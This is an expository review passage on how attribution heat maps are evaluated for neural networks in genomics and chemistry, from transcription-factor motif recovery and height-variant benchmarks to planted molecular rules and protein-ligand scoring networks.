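Zhou and colleagues measured how well a map located a known site by finding the motif-length stretch with the highest total relevance and calculating the fraction of the motif it covered. For Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median fraction was above 0.5 for CTCF with every method. For GATA1 and MAX it was mostly 0.2 to 0.4, although MAX was expected to be easy. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all the maps missed the site.

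Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, point out that even a random map sometimes covers part of a motif. If a motif has $L$ letters and the window has $N$, the average overlap by chance is approximately

$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N-L+1}$$

For the 19-letter CTCF motif in a 512-letter window, the chance level is 0.038. It rises to 0.070 when the calculation allows for binding sites tending to lie near the middle of the window. Across 268 transcription factors, the chance level without this adjustment varied 3.6-fold, so the same raw score can mean different things for different proteins.

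Han and Kim trained their own networks for the same five proteins and made maps with integrated gradients. The table shows how much of the motif these maps recovered, alongside the chance level adjusted for position. The fourth column shows how much higher the network scored than a simple model that only counts short DNA words, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show the network's average output for bound sequences and for random letters.

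| Protein | Motif recovered | Chance level | Lead over word counts | Output, bound DNA | Output, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.319 | 0.797 | 0.303 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.240 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.202 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.745 | 0.983 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.094 | 0.917 | 0.946 |

The maps did better for GATA1, the supposedly difficult case, than for MAX. Most maps covered either nearly all of the motif or almost none of it, which the averages don't show. For SP1 and TBP, the maps did no better than chance.

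When a map misses a known site, the map may be wrong, or the network may not use the site. For SP1 and TBP, good evidence supports the second explanation. Simple word counts did nearly as well as the networks, and the networks gave random letters higher scores than real bound DNA. Human DNA contains unusually few CG pairs except in certain regions, including many promoters, so the networks may score random letters as if they were promoters.

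The TBP motif was also of little use for classifying the training data. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, only 5 percent of the TBP sequences, bound and unbound together, had an annotated site, compared with 41 percent for CTCF. A network must therefore recognise most TBP-bound sequences in some other way. The annotations are also imperfect, because they come from *UniBind*, a database of sites that researchers predicted from ChIP-seq data without confirming each one in the laboratory.

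In silico mutagenesis measures exactly how the network responds to single-letter changes, and its maps also missed the SP1 and TBP sites. Single letters in those sites therefore mattered less to the network than letters elsewhere, unless it had other evidence that could substitute for the site.

Background composition confounds the networks, and the maps may correctly reflect this, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that it confounds the explanations. This is still a problem for a biologist who wants to find binding sites. Solving it would take better training data, such as unbound sequences with a similar mix of short words to the bound ones, rather than a better attribution method.

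### What masking with N measures

Zhou and colleagues also ran deletion tests, replacing letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. For CTCF and Nucleotide Transformer v3, the prediction fell fastest when they replaced letters in the order ranked by in silico mutagenesis. Integrated gradients did best for most of the five proteins. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction stayed high for most of the test with every method. They take this as a sign that none of the methods found what the network was using. But if the network relies on the mix of letters throughout the window, even a perfect map would give the same result, because there is no small set of letters to find.

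Long runs of Ns are unnatural input for a DNA network, just as a review with most of its words missing is for a language model. Han and Kim found that their CTCF network predicted that the protein binds even when every letter was N, with an average output of 0.596. As they masked more letters in order of relevance, the output fell from 0.676 to 0.555, rose to 0.767 when a quarter of the letters were masked, and ended at 0.596. At the first step, random masking lowered the output more, to 0.401. The area under such a curve is therefore weak evidence of the map's quality.

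The test worked better for the other four proteins, whose fully masked outputs were 0.2 or lower. For all four, masking by relevance lowered the output clearly more than masking at random. The maps for two of them, SP1 and TBP, therefore identified letters that affected the network's output, even though they missed nearly every annotated site.

Masking causes a further problem for DNABERT-2, which reads DNA in tokens of several letters, because it changes how the network splits the remaining DNA. Han and Kim found that DNABERT-2 normally splits a 512-letter window into about 112 tokens, but into about 186 after they masked 50 random letters. HyenaDNA reads single letters and doesn't have this problem, so deletion scores for the two networks are hard to compare.

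### Do mathematical guarantees make a map reliable?

Zhou and colleagues argue that mathematical guarantees, such as the completeness of integrated gradients, don't justify using a single method, because they concern the scores and don't ensure that the scores identify biologically meaningful features. This is right, since a mathematically ideal map of a network that uses the wrong features will highlight those features. Zhou and colleagues also cite an impossibility theorem in support, but it concerns whether the scores reveal how the network itself behaves, which is a different question.

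*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output would change if one input changed. For example, a person refused a loan may ask whether a higher credit score would help. The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values, satisfy both.

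A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Network A returns $x$. Network B returns $2x$ up to $x = 0.75$, where its output is 1.5, and then falls at the same rate:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both networks return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a relevance of 1 in both cases. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases the output of A and decreases the output of B, so the user can't predict the direction of the change from the relevance score.

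The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. For any two ways in which the output could depend on an input near its actual value, there are networks that behave in these two ways and give the input the same score. Suppose a user tries to tell the two behaviours apart from the scores alone. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the lowest probabilities of a correct answer among networks with the first and second behaviour, then

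$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1$$

Flipping a coin achieves $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, so no use of the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that interests the user. Second, the networks must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough.

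The guarantee covers every possible network, so the scores could still be useful for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the scores could show which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

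DNA doesn't fit the first assumption well. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a DNA position has only four. However, integrated gradients passes through points between those values, where a network could behave like Network B without affecting its predictions for real DNA. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution with DNA maps, but it doesn't prove that they fail.

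The impossibility result also leaves several options open. If the network is linear, the scores are right. The gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change. For larger changes, the user can run the network many times on altered inputs. If the network's output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90 percent chance of detecting sensitivity to a 5 percent change when checking ten inputs at once. DNA is easier to test because a 512-letter sequence has only 1,536 possible single-letter replacements, and in silico mutagenesis tries them all. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs can avoid it.

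### Predicting height from half a million variants

For the second audit, *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) used a different kind of genetic data. They trained networks to predict height from more than 500,000 variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs. The data came from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. For each variant, the network received 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of one version that a person carried. The researchers made maps for about 33,000 people outside the training data and averaged the size of each variant's score over them. This tested which variants mattered to the network's predictions overall, not whether any one person's map was right.

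They measured three things. Recall is the share of planted variants that a method ranked near the top. The researchers added 400 artificial variants that were correlated with the participants' real heights. There were 100 of each of four kinds:

- Additive variants have an effect that grows with each copy.
- Dominant variants have their full effect with one copy.
- Recessive variants have an effect only with two copies.
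- Epistatic variants come in pairs and affect height only in combination.

To estimate precision, they trained another network with a decoy for every real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling each variant's values between people, which broke any link to height. If the top 1,000 variants include 900 real ones and 100 decoys, about 100 of the real ones are probably there by chance too, so the precision is $1 - 100/900$, or 0.89. This test is fairly lenient. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant with no effect of its own can correlate with height because of its neighbour and still count as correct.

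To measure stability, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by its mean. They also repeated the measurements with noise averaging, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting maps.

The table shows results for the top 1 percent of variants. The overall score combines recall, precision and stability. DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP gave almost the same results as integrated gradients.

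| Method | Recall | Dominant found | Recessive found | Precision | Variation between networks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 99% | 15% | 0.916 | 0.38 | 0.661 |
| Plain gradient, averaged | 0.588 | 99% | 16% | 0.917 | 0.41 | 0.651 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.400 | 39% | 1% | 0.768 | 0.46 | 0.527 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged | 0.610 | 99% | 24% | 0.849 | 0.43 | 0.637 |

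Every heat-map method found all the additive variants and about a fifth of the epistatic ones. The usual statistical test, which examines one variant at a time, found 83 percent of the dominant variants but none of the recessive or epistatic ones, so the maps can reveal effects that this test misses.

A map may miss a variant because the network never learned it. Bastings and colleagues checked for this in their test with planted words, but Reynolds and Pan report no such check. Still, noise averaging raised the share of recessive variants found by integrated gradients from 1 to 24 percent on the same network, so the network must have learned some of the variants that the ordinary maps missed.

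Plain gradients probably did best because they use no baseline. Reynolds and Pan set every variant in the baseline to its most common value. Integrated gradients gives a variant a score of zero in everyone who has that value, just as it gives black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black. If 12 percent of people carry a dominant variant, the other 88 percent score zero, so the average across everyone is about an eighth of the average among carriers. At most about 4 percent of people had two copies of a planted recessive variant, so its average was smaller still. The plain gradient can give a variant a high score even in people who don't carry it.

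This would also explain why noise averaging greatly improved the three methods that use a baseline but barely changed the recall and precision of plain gradients. The noise moves every value slightly away from the baseline, so the zeros disappear.

Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite ranking in *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*. They tested the same four methods on networks that predict which of 24 populations a person comes from. For each method, they shuffled the values of each person's highest-scored variants between people and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was about 0.04 for the three methods with a baseline and 0.20 for plain gradients, compared with 0.48 for shuffling in random order.

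Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues' baseline was the average value of each variant, which few people have exactly. But the choice of baseline can't explain the whole difference, because DeepLIFT still scored 0.049 with a baseline that, like Reynolds and Pan's, gives many variants a score of exactly zero. The two tests also measure different things, so a method that suits one may not suit the other. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues looked for the variants that supported the prediction for one person, and a variant with the usual value may contribute little to it. Reynolds and Pan looked for variants that can affect height in anyone, including rare variants that most people lack.

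### Rules for reporting heat maps

Zhou and colleagues propose seven rules for genomics papers. They consider the first four a minimum because they take little effort:

1. Use at least three methods of different kinds, and report how well they agree.
2. Compare the maps with random scores and with maps of shuffled sequences.
3. Choose numerical criteria before looking at the maps.
4. Report results for all test sequences, and explain how any examples were chosen.

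Zhou and colleagues' first rule, that researchers should stop if the methods strongly disagree, is the most doubtful. Researchers who follow it could discard a sound map only because another method measures something different. Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. Stating what each method measures would help more, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for doing so, which covers choices such as the baseline and the path.

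Han and Kim make the second rule more specific. They would report the chance level for each protein and run two quick checks before making any maps. The first checks whether the network still recognises bound sequences after their letters are shuffled in a way that preserves the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. If it does, its predictions may not depend on the motif. The second checks what the network predicts when every letter is N, which shows whether a deletion test can work.

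The fifth and sixth rules require more computation. Researchers should run deletion tests and compare the results with random deletion. They should also check whether the maps are equally good for confident and uncertain predictions, for GC-rich and AT-rich DNA, and for different functional regions, such as promoters and enhancers.

Last, researchers who test a map in the laboratory should sample targets from the whole range of scores, include known functional sites with low scores, register their choices in advance and publish every result, including failures. The CRISPR experiment on BPNet would not have met this standard because it tested a single hand-picked region.

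## Molecules with a planted binding rule

When a DNA map misses a known binding site, researchers need further tests to find out whether the map or the network is wrong. Chemists can make this easier by inventing the binding rule themselves. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) labelled real molecules by rules about which chemical fragments they contain. They trained networks to predict the labels, then checked whether heat maps highlighted the right atoms.

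Their networks had no information about the 3D positions of atoms, but 3D networks pass information between atoms in much the same way. With a planted rule, the researchers know which atoms a correct map should highlight, which nobody knows for most predictions by 3D networks.

### From a molecule to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element and other properties, such as how many hydrogen atoms it carries, and each bond has numbers for its type. A graph neural network updates the atoms' numbers in rounds. In each round, every atom $i$ receives a message $m_{ji}$ from each neighbour $j$, and a typical update is

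$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{j \in N(i)} m_{ji}\Big)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $b$ is a constant.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of such networks by hand, which makes the process easier to follow. Each message is the product of three terms, one each for the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond. To find a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen), one could set the terms to 1 for an oxygen sender, a carbon receiver and a double bond, and to 0 for anything else. In acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, one carbon has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another. That carbon receives a 1 from the first oxygen and a 0 from the second, and every other atom receives only zeros. The network then takes the largest value in the molecule, which is 1, so it reports a carbonyl group.

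After one round, an atom's numbers depend on its direct neighbours, and after two rounds, also on atoms two bonds away. The largest fragment in *WOMBAT* takes seven rounds to detect. Most networks learn their weights from examples, and many add up or average the atoms' numbers at the end.

As with the entries of a word's vector, adding up the scores of an atom's input numbers gives its relevance. McCloskey and colleagues' networks also had inputs for pairs of atoms, so the researchers gave half of each pair's score to each atom:

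$$R_i = v_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j e_{ij}$$

Here $v_i$ is the score from the atom's own inputs and $e_{ij}$ is the score for the pair. Software then colours the atoms in a drawing of the molecule on a scale from red to blue.

### Sixteen invented rules

McCloskey and colleagues built 16 rules from ten chemical fragments. The simplest rule was "contains a phenyl group", a ring of six carbons attached to the rest of the molecule at one point. Others combined up to four fragments with "and", "or" and "no". The molecules came from Zinc, a database of commercially available compounds. For a rule with two fragments, they chose 1,200 molecules with both, 1,200 with only the first, 1,200 with only the second and 1,200 with neither. This kept one fragment in a rule from predicting another. They set aside about a tenth of the molecules for testing and trained two kinds of graph network, a graph convolution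 network and a message passing neural network (MPNN).

The researchers made the maps with integrated gradients, which one of them, Ankur Taly, had helped to invent. The baseline was a molecule with all its inputs set to zero. An earlier version of the study, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, explains that the researchers included this blank molecule in the training data, labelled as binding half the time, so the networks gave it a score of about 0.5. The networks had seen the baseline in training, but not the points between it and a real molecule.

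The researchers measured both the predictions and the maps by the area under the curve (AUC). For predictions, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a random binding molecule a higher score than a random non-binding one. For maps, it is the probability that a random atom from the rule's fragments has a higher relevance than a random atom elsewhere in the same molecule. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

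In one molecule with a phenyl group, the six ring atoms had relevances of 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the next highest atom had 0.03. Every ring atom outranked every other atom, so the attribution AUC was 1. If there were ten other atoms and one had scored 0.08, it would have outranked one ring atom. Then 59 of the 60 pairs of a ring atom and another atom would have been in the right order, for an AUC of 0.98.

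If a rule forbids a fragment, its atoms should be blue, so the researchers reversed the signs before ranking the atoms. If a rule both required and forbade fragments, they averaged the two results. Some molecules have several correct answers, for example when they contain two phenyl groups and either one satisfies the rule. For these molecules, the researchers used the answer that gave the highest score, which makes the test fairly lenient.

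The table shows results for six of the rules. A primary amine is a nitrogen with two hydrogens, and an ether is an oxygen between two carbons.

| Rule | Graph convolution, prediction | Graph convolution, map | MPNN, prediction | MPNN, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| No primary amine | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
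| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine, carbonyl and no ether | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The maps scored at least 0.97 for the four rules with a single fragment. They scored between 0.60 and 0.93 for the other twelve, although the networks still classified the test molecules almost perfectly.

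### Using the maps to fool the networks

McCloskey and colleagues tested whether the maps or the networks were at fault. They took molecules that a network classified correctly but whose maps highlighted the wrong atoms, changed those atoms slightly, and ran the network again.

One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine, ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. But its map highlighted several atoms in a ring system unrelated to the rule. The researchers altered those atoms and put an extra carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still had all three fragments, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20. In a molecule that satisfied another rule, the map wrongly highlighted a carbonyl carbon. Changing its double bond to a single bond lowered the prediction from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule.

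The researchers found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution AUC. They concluded that the networks had learned coincidences in the data. Chemists don't make molecules at random, so some fragments often occur together. The researchers had balanced the fragments named in each rule, but not all the fragments that often occur with them. For example, if most molecules with the required amine have it next to a certain kind of ring, a network can use the ring as a clue. The test molecules come from the same database and contain the same coincidences, so this shortcut doesn't lower the test score.

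In these cases the map accurately showed what the model relied on, but the model had not learned the planted rule. A chemist who judged the maps by the rule would have wrongly blamed the attribution method. Looking only at test accuracy would have led the chemist to trust the network.

The researchers also tested the networks on nearly every chemically possible molecule within two small edits of the test molecules, a set about 5,000 times larger. For most rules the prediction AUC fell only slightly, so failures were still fairly rare. Using the maps, the researchers found some of these failures after inspecting a few molecules by hand. Without a comparison with randomly chosen edits, it is hard to say how much the maps shortened the search.

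### What this means for real binding data

Nobody knows the full rule for binding to a real protein, so nobody can calculate an attribution AUC for a network trained on real measurements. McCloskey and colleagues propose testing a hypothesis about the rule instead. A chemist relabels the molecules in the real dataset as if the hypothesis were true, trains a network on the new labels, and checks whether the maps match the hypothesis.

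They tried this with molecules collected for the protein ADRB2. They hypothesised that binding requires a benzene ring with a two-carbon chain leading to a positively charged nitrogen. The network's prediction AUC was 1.0 and its attribution AUC was 0.11. A score so far below 0.5 means that most atoms in the hypothesised pattern ranked below atoms outside it. Only the charged nitrogen group stood out consistently. They then made a small change that broke the pattern, and the network still predicted binding with a probability of 0.995.

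The failure shows that a network of this kind would not learn the rule from these molecules even if the rule were true and every label were correct, so it is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. Real data also contain measurement errors, and networks can memorise ligands. If the test fails, McCloskey and colleagues recommend simplifying the network or adding molecules in which the coincidences do not occur. Passing the test would show that the rule can be learned from the data, but a network trained on the real measurements might still learn something else.

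### Which maps suit which networks

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, reused some of these rules to compare attribution methods on four network designs. They trained 195 versions of the networks for each combination they tested and kept the most accurate tenth. They judged the maps by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well the maps match the planted answer.
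- Consistency is how little that accuracy varies among networks that predict equally well.
- Faithfulness, in a narrower sense than usual, is how closely the maps' accuracy follows the network's accuracy when the researchers damage the training data.
- Stability is how little the maps' accuracy changes after small edits to a molecule that affect neither its label nor the prediction.

Class activation mapping (CAM) did best overall, and integrated gradients came second. CAM needs a network that adds up the atoms' final numbers $h_i$ and multiplies them by output weights $w$. Each atom then contributes a separate term to the output, which serves as its score:

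$$R_i = w \cdot h_i$$

By then an atom's numbers contain information from its neighbours, so strictly speaking the score belongs to the atom and its surroundings.

The accuracy of the maps also depended on the network's design. The simplest design, whose messages use only the atoms' own numbers, produced the most accurate maps on average. Maps from a more complex design called Graph Nets varied widely, even though the networks predicted well. Graph Nets keep an extra set of numbers for the whole molecule, and the researchers suggest that information stored there may be hard to assign to atoms. Attention weights made poor maps, though the researchers tried only one way of using them. Maps also became less accurate late in training even though the predictions did not get worse, much as happened in the overfitted DNA networks.

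One of their faithfulness experiments created the kind of coincidence that McCloskey and colleagues had found. The researchers labelled molecules by whether they contained fragment P, then gradually increased the share of molecules with P that also contained fragment Q. The networks became worse at recognising P alone and better at recognising P and Q together. Maps made with CAM and integrated gradients increasingly highlighted both fragments. The experiment gives more systematic evidence than the hand-picked edits did that such maps can reveal a false clue.

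### Pairs of similar compounds

Real measurements sometimes give a partial answer too. Chemists call two similar compounds with very different activity an activity cliff. *GraphCliff* (2025) describes two compounds that differ only at one carbon, which carries two hydrogens in one compound and a double-bonded oxygen in the other. The second compound is 31 times less potent. A good map should assign the difference in potency to the place where the compounds differ. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) tested maps this way on pairs with more than a 100-fold difference in activity.

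Such pairs are hard for graph networks because one small change leaves most atoms' neighbourhoods unchanged. After message passing, the two compounds can have nearly identical representations, so the network predicts similar activity for both.

Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, tried to improve the maps by changing how networks are trained. A loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Besides the usual error in predicted activity, they added a term for each pair of similar compounds:

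$$L = \big[(u_i - u_j) - (y_i - y_j)\big]^2$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the measured activities on a logarithmic scale, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the network's predictions from the differing atoms alone. A 31-fold difference is 1.49 on this scale. If the differing atoms account for only 0.70 of that 1.49, the extra loss is $0.79^2$, or about 0.62, and training pushes the network to assign more of the difference to those atoms.

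The researchers tested the method on 350 proteins, using pairs of compounds that shared at least half of their structure and differed at least tenfold in activity. They checked whether the atoms that differed had a higher average relevance in the more potent compound. They preferred this to checking each atom's colour because a compound can be the stronger in one pair and the weaker in another, which would make the same atoms both red and blue.

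With the new loss, the maps improved for 60 to 66 percent of the proteins, depending on the attribution method. But the average prediction error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 on the logarithmic scale, or from about 2.2-fold to 3-fold. The loss changes the network rather than the attribution method, so the better maps explain a less accurate model. A random forest, an older kind of model that combines many decision trees, still gave the best maps when the researchers masked one atom at a time. All methods did worse when the compounds shared more than about 85 to 90 percent of their structure.

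The test also assumes that the shared atoms don't matter, although a group that helps binding in one molecule may hinder it in another. Shi, Wang and colleagues therefore trained networks on both the shared and the differing parts in *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (2026), and reported better predictions and maps for six proteins. But they assigned pairs to training or testing by the first compound only, so the second compound in a test pair could also appear in training, an overlap that Amara and colleagues had ruled out.

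A graph network also did worse than a random forest in *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery*, which used 298 pairs of similar antibiotics. The random forest's scores for the antibiotics' core structure could explain the difference in activity for 91.6 percent of the pairs, compared with 68.8 percent for the graph network's scores.

### Newer tests, and networks that cannot be wrong

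Recent benchmarks do more to separate the map's mistakes from the model's. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) used 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as finding a phosphorus atom or counting rings. To check that their networks had learned the rules, they replaced the important atoms with carbon. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the score for detecting halogens such as chlorine fell from 99.97 to 0.18. The score for a harder task with hundreds of possible patterns fell only from 94 to 40, so the networks may have relied on other features of the molecules in that task.

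When the pattern was present, integrated gradients ranked its atoms well, with an average attribution AUC of 0.85. When it was absent, only 39 percent of the maps were free of atoms that stood out from the rest, which Proszewska and colleagues count as false signals. But their test ignores the overall size of the scores. An atom with a relevance of 0.003 can count as a false signal if nearly all the others have 0.001, even though nobody would notice the difference on a colour scale shared between molecules.

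*WOMBAT* removes the doubt about the model by using networks built by hand. Matuszek and colleagues built 14, each to detect one fragment, and the networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules. If a map of one of these networks highlights the wrong atoms, the error comes from the attribution method. They built each network with two different final steps, and both versions classified every molecule correctly. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 fragments with one final step, but for only one fragment with the other.

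An irrelevant atom can pick up relevance on the path from the baseline, where the atoms are at partial strength. As a small example, let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if two atoms are present and 0 if they are blank, and let

$$f(a, b) = \min\big(1,\; a(1 + b)\big)$$

For real molecules, the output is 1 if the first atom is present and 0 if it isn't, whether or not the second is present. But while both atoms are at partial strength, the second helps the output reach 1 sooner, so integrated gradients gives the first atom 0.81 and the second 0.19. Occlusion and Shapley values give them 1 and 0. Matuszek and colleagues traced a similar error in one of their networks to a carbon outside the fragment. They also built a network with redundant messages that spread the relevance over many atoms without changing its predictions for real molecules.

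This qualifies the conclusion from 2019. McCloskey and colleagues assumed that integrated gradients was faithful and regarded their successful edits as confirmation. The edits do prove that the networks had not learned the rules. An unexpected red atom alone doesn't prove this, but it is a reason to change that atom and run the network again. *WOMBAT* can't show how often integrated gradients fails on trained networks, and its fragments contain no rings, while several of the 2019 rules involve them.

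Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, are more optimistic. Their network reads a molecule as a string of text instead of a graph. When it predicted which common chemical groups a molecule contained, all five attribution methods highlighted the right atoms. They then trained it to predict whether molecules cause mutations and added wrong labels to the training data. The methods agreed less as accuracy fell, and agreement dropped sharply at around 65 percent accuracy. The first result fits the high scores for single fragments in 2019. The second is a reason to distrust maps of inaccurate models, but the 2019 results for combined rules show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct map.

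Planted rules can also involve 3D shape. Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction*, labelled molecules by whether they could fit an arrangement of chemical features in space, based on how drugs bind to three proteins involved in cancer. The models had only 2D descriptions of the molecules. For the protein with the most complex arrangement, the graph network had a prediction AUC of 0.83, and the maps did not single out the relevant features. The models also had trouble with altered molecules that no longer fitted the arrangement, so the maps may be poor partly because the models had not fully learned the rule.

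## Explaining predicted binding between a drug molecule and a protein

The planted rules in the previous section depended only on the ligand, but how strongly a drug binds also depends on the protein. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket of a protein, where atoms of the two molecules attract or repel each other. From a 3D structure of the bound pair, called a complex, a chemist wants to learn how strongly the molecules bind and which contacts hold them together. Knowing this helps the chemist decide which parts of the ligand to keep and which to change.

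Researchers usually train networks for this task on PDBbind, a collection of about 20,000 complexes with measured binding strength, or affinity. The scale is

$$\mathrm{p}K = -\log_{10} K$$

where $K$ is roughly the concentration of ligand, in moles per litre, at which half of the protein molecules carry one. Strong binding means a small $K$ and a high p$K$, and each step of 1 is a tenfold difference.

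A network can predict p$K$ without using the contacts. If ten similar ligands in the training data have values around 8, a guess of 8 for the eleventh will often be about right. A chemist who wants to improve the contacts needs to know whether the network is doing this.

### A complex as a 3D image

Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring*, explained a network that reads a protein-ligand complex as a 3D grid, much as other networks read a photograph as pixels. The grid is a cube 24 ångströms wide, with a point every half ångström (a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long). Each point has 35 densities, one for each type of atom in the protein or ligand, instead of a pixel's three colour values. An atom looks like a small blurred ball. The network predicts the affinity and the probability that the ligand's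 position, called its pose, is correct.

The researchers coloured the atoms in three ways. The first, masking, is a form of occlusion. For the ligand, they removed both single atoms and connected fragments of up to six bonds, and averaged the results. For the protein, they removed whole amino acids to save computation. When the network was nearly certain that a pose was right, removing any one atom barely changed the score, so every atom looked unimportant. Removing fragments partly solved this.

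They also calculated the gradient of the score with respect to each atom's position. This gradient is an arrow that shows which way to move the atom to raise the score. If the network scores the ligand's current position higher than any nearby position, all the arrows have zero length, even for atoms that contribute a lot to the score.

The third method was a modified form of LRP, needed because most of the grid is empty. A unit in the first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + b)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the densities around it and $b$ is a constant. In empty space $z$ is zero, but the unit still outputs $b$ if $b$ is positive. Later layers can use that output, so LRP assigns relevance to the unit. The basic rule then divides this relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, which are all zero. In the $\epsilon$ version of LRP, every input gets a share of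 $0/\epsilon = 0$, so the relevance disappears and the atoms' scores no longer add up to the output.

Hochuli and colleagues' version, conserved LRP (CLRP), adds up the relevance $S$ of all units with $z = 0$ and divides it among the other units in the layer:

$$R_j^{\text{new}} = R_j + \frac{z_j}{Z}\,S$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $z$ over the layer. Suppose two units near atoms have relevances of 3 and 1 and $z$ values of 4 and 1, and a unit in empty space has a relevance of 2. The first two units receive 4/5 and 1/5 of that 2, which raises their relevances to 4.6 and 1.4. The total is still 6.

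This keeps the total constant, but an atom can be assigned relevance from an empty region on the other side of the pocket. The researchers therefore also drew the original relevance of the empty space as coloured clouds, which can show a chemist gaps next to the ligand where it might be extended. For a drug-like molecule in the HIV protease, the space just outside the pocket had negative relevance, which suggests that filling it would raise the score. Some other molecules that bind this protein do extend into that space.

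The three methods agreed on very little. Within each complex, the correlations between two methods' atom scores were mostly spread around zero, with some agreement only between gradients and CLRP. This is partly expected, because the gradients concern movement. But masking and CLRP both estimate how much each atom contributes to the same score. In one complex, CLRP highlighted a phosphate group, while masking highlighted other hydrogen-bonding atoms but not the phosphate's oxygens. A chemist could draw different conclusions from the two methods about which part of the ligand to keep.

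Masking and gradients both indicated a possible flaw in the network. In a complex of the enzyme ribonuclease A, a flat ring in the ligand stacks against a ring in the protein, which normally helps binding. The masking map showed most of the ligand's ring as unfavourable, and the gradient arrows pointed away from the protein's ring. Hochuli and colleagues concluded that the network had probably not learned that such stacking helps, and suggested adding more examples of it to the training data if the same error appeared in other complexes.

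Researchers have made heat maps for several other grid networks, usually judging them on a few examples. *Sfcnn* shows a map of the hormone progesterone in its receptor, with the hottest areas mainly around the ligand. The researchers took this as a sign that contacts between water-repelling parts of the two molecules were important. But a network that simply recognised progesterone would also produce hot areas around it. *PlayMolecule Glimpse*, which presents a tool for colouring atoms in another grid network, suggests that a network could take an even simpler shortcut and get fairly good results from molecular weight, because heavier ligands tend to bind more strongly.

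### InteractionNet and the hydrogen bonds

A grid network assigns relevance to points in space, and several atoms may overlap at one point. A graph network assigns it to individual atoms, because each atom is a node. Unlike a grid, a graph also has edges connecting the atoms, which *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* scores by removing one at a time.

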